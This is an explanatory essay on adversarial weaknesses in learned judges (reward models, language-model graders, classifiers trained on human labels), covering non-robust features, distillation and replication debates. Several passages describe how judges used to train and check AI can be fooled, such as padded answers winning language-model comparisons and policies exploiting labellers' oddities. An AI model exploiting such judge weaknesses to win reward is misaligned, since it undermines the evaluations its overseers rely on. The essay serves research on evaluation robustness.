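# Adversarial vulnerabilities in learned imitations of human judgement

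## What is a learned judge, and what would it mean for weaknesses to carry over?

A learned judge is a model that developers train or prompt to give the verdict a human evaluator would give. It might sort photographs into categories, predict the mark a teacher would give an essay, or pick the chatbot answer a reader would prefer. Developers use learned judges to evaluate and train AI systems. In training, the system produces an answer, the judge scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

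A stand-in of this kind can repeat the mistakes of the people whose verdicts it learned from, and it can also make mistakes that those people would not. For example, in 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel a picture. The network had learned from labels supplied by people, yet people still saw the right object in the altered picture. So a model can match human judgement closely on ordinary inputs and still have weaknesses that no human has. Whether learned judges in general have such weaknesses matters to anyone who uses one to train or check an AI system.

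### Why developers replace human evaluators

Learned judges are used mainly because human judgement is too expensive and slow to collect in the volume that training requires. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs using only people's opinions of which behaviour looked better. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward. This takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and having a person rate all of it would be "prohibitively expensive". Instead, contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, typically spending three to five seconds on a pair. A model learned to predict their choices and supplied the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions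 with its environment, which took them between 30 minutes and five hours.

The same arrangement was later applied to language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with a team of 40 contractors. The contractors wrote example answers to prompts in a set of about 13,000 and ranked the system's own answers to prompts in a set of about 33,000. The last stage of training used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and the learned judge did all the scoring.

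Teams that only want to test a finished system face the same bottleneck. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites work by Croxford and colleagues in which a model cut evaluation time by 96% compared with human experts on a clinical task. Human ratings also vary from rater to rater. According to *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026), practical systems often run automatic judges continuously while people audit samples. Extra verdicts from a model cost very little, but *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) treats high agreement with people as weak grounds for dropping human review, and proposes using model ratings to supplement a planned sample of human ones.

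### The main kinds of learned judge

The simplest kind of learned judge is a classifier trained on human labels. People assign each photograph or comment to a category, and the model learns to assign the same categories. A predictor of human ratings works the same way but outputs a number, such as the score from one to five that a reader would give a translation.

A reward model also outputs a number, but it learns from comparisons. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people compare two things more easily than they put an absolute score on one. To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, every item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a person prefers one item to another depends on the two strengths. If answer A has strength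 p and answer B has strength q, then

P(A preferred to B) = p / (p + q).

It is convenient to write the strengths as exponentials of scores that can take any value, p = exp(a) and q = exp(b), which gives

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The strengths are 7.39 and 2.72, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%. A gap of 3 between the scores would raise it to 95%. Training compares these predictions with what people chose. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. The algorithm then adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty.

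The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to both changes no prediction, and a single score means little by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons, and recommends testing it on comparisons held back from training and checking its calibration and the behaviour it leads to. Christiano and colleagues liken the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. They also allowed for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the predicted 73% in the example above to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%. This corrects for random errors but not for consistent biases. If people consistently favour longer answers, for example, training cannot separate this bias from a real preference, and the scores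 will include it.

A language-model judge is a general language model that developers ask to grade or compare answers in place of a person. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe judges that compare two answers, grade a single answer, or grade with a reference solution. GPT-4, then the strongest model they tried, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. *JudgeBench* (2024) describes judges that need only a prompt, judges that are trained further for the task, and judges that combine several models. A judge that works from a prompt alone is less closely tied to human judgement than a reward model is, because it has usually not been trained on the verdicts of the particular evaluators it replaces. Zheng and colleagues attribute its similarity to human judges to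 the human feedback used earlier to train it as a chatbot.

Finally, developers can train a policy (the system under training, whose outputs a judge would score) to imitate people directly. In the first stage of InstructGPT's training, the model learned to reproduce the contractors' written answers before developers introduced a reward model. An imitating policy is itself a learned judge when it copies verdicts, such as forecasts or grades.

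All of these models imitate particular people. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. In a preliminary check, labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as labellers who had produced some. The result therefore did not depend on the quirks of a few individuals, though it could still depend on quirks that most labellers share.

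### Teachers and students

In machine learning, training a model to reproduce the outputs of another judge is called distillation. The judge is the teacher and the model is the student. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to 2006, when Buciluă and colleagues fitted a small model to the predictions of a large collection of models. Hinton and colleagues gave it its standard form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Their student learns from all the probabilities the teacher assigns. A bare label for a photograph would be "dog", while the teacher's output might be 90% dog, 9% wolf and 1% everything else. The student learns from the extra figures which mistakes are nearly reasonable.

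Training on the teacher's probabilities instead of ordinary labels can make a model much more accurate. In a speech-recognition experiment, Hinton and colleagues trained models on 3% of the data. The model trained with ordinary labels reached 44.5% accuracy on the test set, and the one trained with the teacher's probabilities reached 57.0%, close to the 58.9% of a model trained on all the data with ordinary labels.

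A learned judge is a student whose teacher is a person. It usually gets less information about each item than the student in that experiment did, because a person tends to give a single verdict without the spread of probabilities behind it. The student has to infer the rest, including how the verdict would change if the item were slightly different.

### Copied and introduced weaknesses

The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes adversarial examples as "specially prepared data that looks ordinary to humans" but that a model interprets radically differently. For a learned judge, an adversarial example is an input chosen to make the model err where a person judging carefully would not. The definition specifies careful judgement because a hurried rater may miss things they would catch with another minute.

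A learned judge's weakness is copied if it reproduces one the human judge has, and introduced if the human judge lacks it and learning adds it. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014) recounts an old story, which it treats as apocryphal, about a network that was supposed to tell tanks from trucks in aerial photographs but had learned about parking lots instead. Whether or not the story is true, it describes an introduced weakness, because whoever labelled the photographs was looking at the vehicles.

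Person and model can each err or judge correctly, which gives four cases:

| Person | Model | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| errs | errs | a shared weakness, copied if the model learned it from the person | A teacher gives long essays higher marks than they deserve, and a model trained on those marks does the same. |
| judges correctly | errs | an introduced weakness | A driver reads a stop sign with a few stickers on it as a stop sign; a classifier labels it a speed limit. |
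| errs | judges correctly | a human weakness that did not carry over | A tired teacher favours whichever of two equal essays comes first; a model that scores each essay separately cannot. |
| judges correctly | judges correctly | no weakness on this input | An essay answers the wrong question, and both teacher and model mark it down. |

Researchers worried early on that learned judges would copy human weaknesses. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warns against testing a model with the same labellers whose preferences trained it. Training pushes the model to exploit oddities in the labelling process, so a good result shows only that the model fits those labellers. Better imitation would not fix this, because a perfect copy of the labellers would have the same oddities.

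A model can share a weakness with people without having copied it from them, though. Zheng and colleagues gave language-model judges pairs of similar answers and then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases, and the other two models they tested did worse. People also show a bias towards certain positions, and the models could have learned theirs from people. Zheng and colleagues suspected either the training data or the way these models process text from left to right, but left the question open. If the architecture is responsible, the model's bias resembles the human one but was not copied from it. To show that a weakness is copied, an experimenter would have to change the teacher's verdicts and see whether the student's weakness changed with them.

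### The exchange under "Learning the prior"

A short exchange on the forum LessWrong contains an argument for expecting introduced weaknesses. In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (2020) proposed a way to make a model's predictions rest on human beliefs. Suppose there are past questions with known answers and new questions about the coming years. The usual approach trains a network on the past questions and applies it to the new ones, and the network extends the pattern in whatever way its training procedure happens to favour. In the simplest version of Christiano's alternative, people study the past data and forecast the answers to a random sample of the new questions. A model learns to predict those forecasts, then predicts what people would forecast for the remaining questions. People do the reasoning from past to future, and the model only has to imitate them on questions from the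 same pool.

Between one and three years later, a reader, ViktoriaMalyasova, asked whether an image classifier trained by this method would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples. The account that had published the post, paulfchristiano, replied that it would: "We're just aiming for a distillation of the overseer's judgments". According to the reply, existing classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, are already distillations of that kind, so the new model would be vulnerable for the same reason. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, lists the post under the name of Paul Christiano, who is also the first author of the 2017 work on learning from human preferences.

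The reply argues by analogy and reports no experiment, but the analogy is very close. ImageNet's labels are human judgements, and training on them did not give classifiers the human ability to ignore tiny changes to a picture. Calling the labeller an "overseer" would probably not change that. The reply doesn't explain why classifiers fail to learn this ability. One possible explanation is that they rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the right label on ordinary data but that a small change to the input can reverse.

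Earlier comments on the post supply some of the missing argument. One reader, wangscarpet, pointed out that two networks of different design, trained on the same human answers, would almost surely disagree on some inputs. Since the people were the same, the difference must come from the networks. Daniel Kokotajlo raised the problem of rare failures. Suppose a model trains on N human answers, then handles 10N more questions, and gives a catastrophic answer once in every 10N questions on average. Training would expose the fault only about one time in ten, yet the chance of at least one catastrophe in use would be about 63%. Christiano agreed that his method bounds only average quality. He had meant to reduce a harder problem to one of robustness, which would still need its own solution. An adversary makes matters worse because it can search for a question that makes the model fail, rather than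 drawing questions at random.

### What a clean demonstration requires

To show that a learned judge has an introduced weakness, an experiment has to establish that the model agrees with people on ordinary inputs and that altering an input changes the model's verdict but not people's.

A learned judge imitates human judgement only if it generally agrees with people on ordinary answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded answers that language models had written for the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. Although it was given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, its scores were uniformly higher than the human committee's, and it largely overlooked the legal and logical flaws that the committee listed. Showing that a doctored answer could fool this judge would add little, because it already misjudged ordinary ones.

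The test for a changed verdict depends on the kind of judge. A classifier has to switch labels. With a reward model, the altered answer has to score higher than one it previously scored below. A change in its raw score is not enough, because only the differences between scores are meaningful. With a language-model judge, the experimenter also has to rule out chance variation. Zheng and colleagues did this by checking that their judges rated identical answers as a tie.

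Experimenters can easily assume, without checking, how people would judge an altered input. Zheng and colleagues took 23 chatbot answers that contained a list and padded each one with a reworded copy of the list that added no information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded version as better in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. The study measured failure by the model's verdict alone. Most readers would presumably find the repetition annoying, but some raters do reward length, and if enough of them preferred the padded answers, people would share the weakness. Testing this requires showing the same pairs to several people, because raters often disagree. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the researchers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time when picking the best of four texts, where guessing would have given 25%. With that much disagreement,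 one rater's unchanged verdict proves little, so the experimenter has to compare how often people choose each answer before and after the alteration.

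## Why would a model trained on people's verdicts be fooled where people are not?

Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting people's verdicts, regardless of how it arrives at them. If a pattern in the input tends to go along with a verdict, using it improves the model's predictions, even if no person has ever noticed the pattern. Someone who disturbs the pattern can then change the model's verdict.

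Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) developed this idea into a theory in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* and tested it on image classifiers. They argued that non-robust features are real patterns in ordinary datasets, although people cannot see them. Training therefore rewards a classifier for relying on these patterns. Many earlier researchers had treated adversarial examples as aberrations caused by the huge number of dimensions in an image or by chance patterns in a limited training set.

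### Useful and robustly useful features

Let each input x have a label y, which is +1 or −1 (cat or dog, say). A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal in a photograph looks. Ilyas and colleagues rescale every feature so that its average over the data is zero and its variance is one. They call a feature ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

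E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ.

E stands for the average over the data. The product y·f(x) is positive when the sign of the feature matches the label, so its average measures how strongly the feature and the label are correlated. A feature that always equals the label has a usefulness of 1, and a feature unrelated to the label has a usefulness of 0.

The second definition adds an adversary, who may change x by any amount δ from a permitted set Δ, such as all changes too small for a person to notice. A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

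E[min over δ in Δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A feature is robust if it still correlates positively with the label, on average, after an adversary makes the worst permitted change to each input. A useful non-robust feature has a clearly positive correlation with the label on unaltered inputs, but under attack the correlation becomes negative, so the feature points to the wrong label on average.

*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. An adversary who can change it by 0.1 lowers its usefulness only to 0.9, so it is robust. If another number in the input is 0.05 for every cat and −0.05 for every dog, it separates the animals just as well, and after rescaling its usefulness is also 1. But a change of 0.1 turns 0.05 into −0.05, so its usefulness under attack is −1.

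In this theory, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total. Ordinary training adjusts the weights until the total matches the labels as well as possible. That objective does not include the adversary's change δ, so nothing in it favours the first cat feature over the second. Adversarial training changes the objective. For each training example, the algorithm first searches for the permitted change that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the changed example. This penalises weight on features that an adversary can reverse.

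### Removing non-robust features from a dataset

If non-robust features make classifiers vulnerable, ordinary training on data without them should produce a more robust model. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as frogs and trucks. Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the fragile ones, so they used a robust model as a filter:

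1. They trained a classifier adversarially, so that it would rely mainly on robust features.
2. They took a training image, such as a frog, and recorded the values in the classifier's last hidden layer, which it combines to reach its verdict.
3. They started from a different training image, chosen at random, and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 small steps until it produced nearly the same values in that layer.
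4. They gave the resulting image the label "frog" and added it to a new dataset.
5. They trained a fresh classifier on the new dataset by ordinary means, and tested it on the original test images.

Starting from a random image removes the non-robust features. Any feature the robust model ignores stays roughly as it was in that image, which is unrelated to the frog's label, so the feature no longer predicts the label.

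The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images and robust accuracy under attacks of two sizes. Ilyas and colleagues measured the size of an attack as the square root of the sum of squared changes to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. If spread evenly over an image, the larger attack would change each value by about 0.009, or roughly two of the 255 brightness steps.

| Training | No attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
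|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original dataset | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original dataset | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, stripped dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the stripped dataset produced a classifier that withstood the smaller attack on nearly half the images, compared with about one in 22 for a classifier trained on the original data. As a control, the researchers rebuilt the images in the same way but used an ordinary classifier as the filter. This gave almost no robustness, so rebuilding the images alone does not help. They got the same results when the new classifier had a different architecture from the filter, which suggests that the images were not just a coded copy of one network's weights.

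The stripped dataset still gave much less robustness than adversarial training. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and found a larger gap under stronger attacks. When each pixel value could change by at most 3 steps out of 255, the classifier trained on stripped data had a robust accuracy of 42.2%. With a limit of 8 steps, this fell to 2.0%, while an adversarially trained classifier kept 61.6%. They then used the classifier trained on stripped data as the filter for a second round, and the images it produced resembled those from an ordinary classifier. They concluded that it had found non-robust features again. Changing the data therefore affected robustness a great deal but did not secure it, which matters for attempts to pass robustness from a teacher to a student.

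### Training on labels that look wrong

A second pair of experiments tested whether non-robust features alone can teach a model a task. Ilyas and colleagues took an ordinary classifier and a set of training images. For each image, they chose a target category, altered the image very slightly until the classifier assigned it to the target, and then labelled it as the target. A person might see an obvious picture of a dog labelled "ship".

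They made two datasets this way. In one they drew the targets at random, and in the other they used the next category on a fixed list, so the target for every dog might be "frog" and for every frog "horse". They trained a fresh classifier on each dataset and tested it on unaltered images with the correct labels. They also ran the experiments on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs of animals in nine groups.

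| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, shifted targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the random-target dataset, what a person sees in an image has no relation to its label, so the second classifier had to learn from the alterations. From them it learned to recognise real dogs and ships in unaltered images. If the alterations had only exploited quirks of the first classifier, the second would have learned nothing from them about ordinary photographs.

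The shifted-target dataset is a harder test because the visible content of each image predicts the wrong label. A classifier could fit the training data by learning to label anything that looks like a dog a "frog", and it would then mislabel every real dog. When Ilyas and colleagues checked the classifier's answers on real images, 43.7% were correct and only 16.2% followed the shifted labels. The classifier had evidently relied more on patterns people cannot see than on those they can.

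The shifted targets also address a possible flaw in the random-target experiment. Altering an image slightly towards "ship" might make the visible features of ships a little stronger, and a classifier could learn from that. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues point out that with shifted targets, the visible features of the original category remain at full strength and would lead a classifier to the wrong category, so such a faint trace could not explain the result.

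As a further check, the researchers made the alterations with an adversarially trained classifier, which makes little use of non-robust features. The new classifier's accuracy fell to 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with shifted ones. With shifted targets, 65.5% of its answers followed the shifted labels, so this time it had learned the visible features under the wrong names.

Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report several successful replications of these results and no failed ones, and Crawford and colleagues reached 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with shifted ones. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-target experiment on five sets of medical images, where the training images would have looked mislabelled to a specialist.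 Their classifiers reached 59.24% on a set of tissue images, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%.

Mouton and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a classifier loses when its developer discourages such features. On the tissue images, a classifier free to use every feature reached 88.55%, and an adversarially trained one reached 76.08%. A developer who looks only at accuracy on ordinary images would choose the first, although attacks reduced its accuracy almost to zero.

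None of this shows that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues allowed for other causes, and the published replies to their work dispute how much the theory explains.

The theory does explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Networks trained on similar data are likely to find similar non-robust features. To check this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a shifted-target dataset made with one network. That network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from the dataset. If learned judges behave the same way, a second judge trained on the same verdicts would give less protection than it seems to.

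### Predicting a verdict and using a cue

These experiments concern categories of objects, but the same reasoning applies to any verdict. A judge uses a feature if changing that feature alone would change the verdict. A feature predicts the verdict if the two are correlated across ordinary inputs. A training set of inputs and verdicts shows which features predict the verdict, but usually gives little evidence of which ones the judge uses.

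Suppose a teacher marks essays purely on the quality of the argument, and pupils who argue well also tend to use semicolons. Semicolons will then predict high marks, even though the teacher ignores them. A model trained on the marks may give credit for semicolons, which will slightly improve its predictions on ordinary essays. But adding semicolons to a weak essay will then raise the model's mark without changing the teacher's. To learn that semicolons are irrelevant, the model would need examples where their use doesn't vary with the quality of the argument, such as the same essay marked with and without them. Few collections of human verdicts contain many such pairs.

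People can see semicolons, so a developer might think of testing for them. The patterns in the image experiments are harder to guard against because nobody can describe them. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues compare their result to the way networks "distill" a decision boundary from human annotators, which is similar to Christiano's reply about ImageNet. The network can learn from the labels how the annotators classified ordinary photographs, but not which changes they would ignore.

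Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "human phenomenon" because people decide which changes count as small. They analysed a mathematical case in which the data for two categories form overlapping bell-shaped clouds. With ordinary training, the classifier learns to measure distance relative to the spread of the data, so a small step counts as large in a direction where the data vary little. The adversary's changes, however, are limited by ordinary distance. They proved that the mismatch between these two measures makes the classifier vulnerable, and that for a given total spread the vulnerability is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions. Adversarial training produces a blend of the two measures, in effect giving the classifier the human idea of a small change, which the labels don't contain.

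Fragile patterns can also cause mistakes without an attack. Mouton and colleagues tested their classifiers on images with added noise, blurring and similar damage. On the tissue images, the classifier free to use every feature fell to 24.89%, while the adversarially trained one kept 45.78%. The adversarially trained classifier did better on four of the five image sets.

In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes among 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs by comparing an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one of the same design. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.00% of the photographs, and the adversarially trained one alone was right on 4.28%. When they filtered out fine detail, the ordinary network's accuracy on the first group fell from 100% to 23.7%. A milder filter raised its accuracy on the second group from zero to 31.8%,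 which suggests that fine detail had been misleading it there. Its accuracy could only fall in the first group and only rise in the second, so almost any change to the images would have caused some of this movement. With the milder filter, the ordinary network still correctly classified 85.1% of the photographs that both networks had originally got right. By these figures, fragile patterns help the ordinary network more often than they mislead it, which is why training keeps them.

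### A worked example

A small calculation shows how a student can agree with a judge almost perfectly and still be easy to fool. It adapts a model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018).

Each input is a list of 1,001 numbers. The correct verdict y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The first number, x1, always equals y. The judge looks only at x1 and gives its sign as the verdict. The other thousand numbers are weak features. Each has a mean of 0.1y and a standard deviation of 1, so the sign of any one of them matches y only slightly more often than a coin toss would.

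The student is a linear model that multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and gives the sign of the total as its verdict. Its weights start at zero. The first training step changes each weight in proportion to the average of y times the corresponding number. This average is 1 for x1 and 0.1 for each weak feature, so the weights become proportional to (1, 0.1, ..., 0.1).

When y is +1, the first number adds 1 to the student's score and the weak features add 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10 on average, so the mean score is 11. The noise has a variance of 1,000 × 0.1² = 10, or a standard deviation of 3.16. The student disagrees with the judge only when its score falls below zero, which is about 3.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the two agree about 99.97% of the time.

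Now an adversary lowers every number by 0.2. The first number falls to 0.8, which is still positive, so the judge's verdict stays the same. The student's score falls by 0.2 × (1 + 1,000 × 0.1) = 20.2, so its mean drops from 11 to −9.2. The student now gives the wrong verdict on about 99.8% of inputs. When y is −1, the adversary raises every number by 0.2, and the same thing happens with the signs reversed.

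Each of these changes is small compared with the noise in a weak feature, so no single number looks suspicious. Together they have a large effect because they all push the score in the same direction. If the adversary instead moved each number up or down by 0.2 at random, the changes would mostly cancel, the score would typically move by only about 0.7, and the student would still agree with the judge about 99.97% of the time. Testing the student with random disturbances would therefore miss the weakness.

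The definitions of usefulness show where the weakness lies:

| Feature | Usefulness | Usefulness after the worst change of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| One weak feature | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Average of all the weak features | 0.95 | −0.95 |

Averaging removes most of the noise and leaves the shared signal, so a thousand poor predictors combine into a very good one. But the signal is still tiny. The average is only about 0.1 or −0.1, so a change of 0.2 takes it from one to the other. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) showed that a linear feature's usefulness under attack equals its ordinary usefulness minus a penalty proportional to the size of the attack. For the average of the weak features, an attack of size 0.2 carries a penalty of 1.91, which lowers its usefulness from 0.95 to −0.95 (figures are rounded).

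Agreement on ordinary data therefore cannot settle whether a student is robust. A second student that ignores x1, the only feature the judge uses, and relies on the weak features would still agree with the judge about 99.92% of the time. On a test of 1,000 ordinary inputs, both students would be expected to disagree with the judge less than once. A third student that used only x1 would never disagree, and no change smaller than 1 would fool it. It would be hard to tell the three students apart with an ordinary test of that size.

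Something similar can happen with real data. Tsipras and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten fives from sevens, and it put weight even on pixels that had very little to do with the answer. It classified 92.10% of test images correctly, but only 14.95% when an adversary could change each pixel by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### How more training or data would change the example

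The student's weakness in the worked example comes from stopping after one step, and further training can remove it. Suppose the student keeps training to minimise the squared difference between its score and the judge's verdict. Since x1 matches the verdict exactly, a weight of 1 on x1 and 0 on everything else leaves no error. With at least 1,001 training examples, these are in practice the only weights with no error, and a student that trains for long enough will reach them. With fewer examples, many sets of weights fit the verdicts perfectly. Training that starts with all weights at zero then settles on the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, which spreads some of the weight over the weak features.

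The student's robustness also depends on how training measures error. To keep its average score on the correct side after the 0.2 change, the student needs a weight on x1 more than 125 times the weight on each weak feature. After the first step the ratio is 10. With the logarithmic penalty common for reward models, the ratio keeps rising, but ever more slowly, because almost no penalty is left to reduce once the student scores nearly every example correctly by a wide margin. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar two-dimensional case in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate, fragile one.

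Adversarial training directly discourages a model from using weak features. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for a model of this kind, the best weight on every weak feature is zero if the adversary can change each number by at least twice the mean of a weak feature. In the example, that threshold is 0.2.

Limited data can also create fragile features by chance. Tsipras and colleagues compare this to tossing a fair coin, where 10,000 tosses typically leave a gap of around 100 between heads and tails. Similarly, a feature unrelated to the verdict will usually correlate slightly with it in a finite training set, and ordinary training will give that feature some weight. More data weakens these accidental correlations, but it does not remove weak features that really predict the verdict.

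In the original version of the model, even unlimited data does not help. There, x1 matches the correct label with a probability p below 1, such as 95%, so the weak features carry information that x1 lacks. An adversary can make the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label, so whatever the classifier learned from them pushes it toward the wrong label. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with an error rate of at most d on ordinary inputs has a robust accuracy of at most d × p/(1 − p). If p is 95%, a classifier that is normally right 99% of the time is right at most 19% of the time under attack.

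A model trained on the verdicts of the judge in the worked example does not face this trade-off, because x1 predicts those verdicts perfectly. It could face the trade-off if it could not detect the judge's cue reliably. Suppose a teacher marks essays on the quality of the argument, and a model can recognise a good argument only 95% of the time. Any pattern that helps with the remaining 5% will improve the model's agreement with the teacher, so training will reward the model for using it, no matter how easy the pattern is to fake.

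## Are adversarial examples useful features or faults of training?

The relabelling experiments showed that some adversarial examples exploit patterns that predict the right label on ordinary photographs. Others might exploit a fault, which is a sensitivity that the model acquired by accident and that doesn't help it with new, ordinary inputs. The difference matters for learned judges because better training might remove faults, but training on people's verdicts favours any pattern that predicts those verdicts.

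Engstrom and colleagues call the two possibilities "World 1" and "World 2". In World 1, a classifier gives a large weight to a pattern unrelated to the label in ordinary photographs, and an attacker changes its prediction by slightly strengthening or weakening that pattern. A second classifier trained on the resulting adversarial examples would learn the same useless pattern and do badly on ordinary photographs. In World 2, the pattern is useful, so the second classifier does well. Ilyas and colleagues had found that the second classifier did well. In August 2019, the online journal Distill published several replies that tested the limits of this result.

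### Adversarial examples without useful features

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples are faults of training. Nakkiran produced adversarial examples for one classifier while requiring that ten others, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, still gave the right answer. Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-target experiment, in which a new classifier trains on altered images that all carry the wrong label. In the table, each pixel value could change by at most 8 steps out of 255.

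| Measure | Ordinary adversarial examples | Nakkiran's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the classifier they were made for | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Lead a newly trained classifier to the same wrong answer | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on them, a new classifier labels real images correctly | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on them, a new classifier follows the shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The classifier trained on Nakkiran's examples had learned to give the visible objects the wrong names. The alterations taught it nothing useful about real images. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the result and argued that it supported part of their theory. In their view, examples that do not fool other networks also do not teach them anything, as one would expect if adversarial examples transfer between networks because of shared useful features.

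The middle column also qualifies the original finding, because with these alterations the new classifier followed the visible content more often than the invisible patterns. When Nakkiran measured the size of the attack differently, the classifier followed the invisible patterns more often, with 33.2% of answers correct and 27.3% matching the shifted labels. A classifier's preference for invisible patterns therefore depends partly on how the experimenter makes the data.

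Nakkiran's other example was a task with no fragile patterns to learn. Every image was either all black or all white, with a little random noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels were wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a standard network on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9% of the training labels. A change of 0.01 was then enough to change its classification of almost every test image.

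The wrong labels make the network vulnerable. To match them, it has to classify a few white images as black, although they differ from other white images only in their noise, so its output must change sharply over tiny distances. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, because it had learned the difference between black and white but had not yet memorised the wrong labels.

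Human judgements also contain errors and disagreements, so a reward model trained until it reproduces every choice could develop the same kind of fault. Christiano and colleagues allow for random answers, which should reduce this risk by limiting the penalty for disagreeing with any one choice to about 3.0.

Nakkiran also objected to the definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, such as an image's overall brightness, one can define a second function that equals it on every natural image but has the opposite sign on slightly altered ones. This second function is useful and non-robust by Ilyas and colleagues' definition, so every dataset contains such features. The objection is sound, but it does not invalidate the experiments, because they concern the features that networks actually learn. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that a more precise definition was still needed.

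### Leakage, distillation and fragile correlations

Faint visible traces of the target category might partly explain the random-target result. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect with a classifier that could use only ten provably robust features. After training on the random-target version of CIFAR-10, it labelled 23.5% of real test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Ilyas and colleagues' unrestricted network reached 63.3%, so visible traces could account for a substantial part of that result. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which appears to be the figure for a different image set.) The 23.5% is a minimum, since a more complex classifier might extract more from the same traces.

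The same method gave 6.81% accuracy on the shifted-target version, where the visible content points to the wrong label. That is worse than guessing, so the shifted-target experiment is the better evidence for useful non-robust features.

In his reply, Eric Wallace interpreted all these experiments as distillation, in which a new model acquires some of an existing model's abilities by training on images paired with labels that the existing model determines. Wallace showed that this can happen without any adversarial examples. He took a model that recognises handwritten digits, kept only the images it got wrong, and trained a new model on those images labelled with the first model's wrong answers. The new model did much better than chance on the original test, although it had never seen a correctly labelled digit.

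Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restated their own hypothesis. Since the effect held across architectures, the second network had to be learning the same features as the first. For example, a mediocre classifier might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". A new model trained on such mistakes learns the same association, which helps it recognise real frogs.

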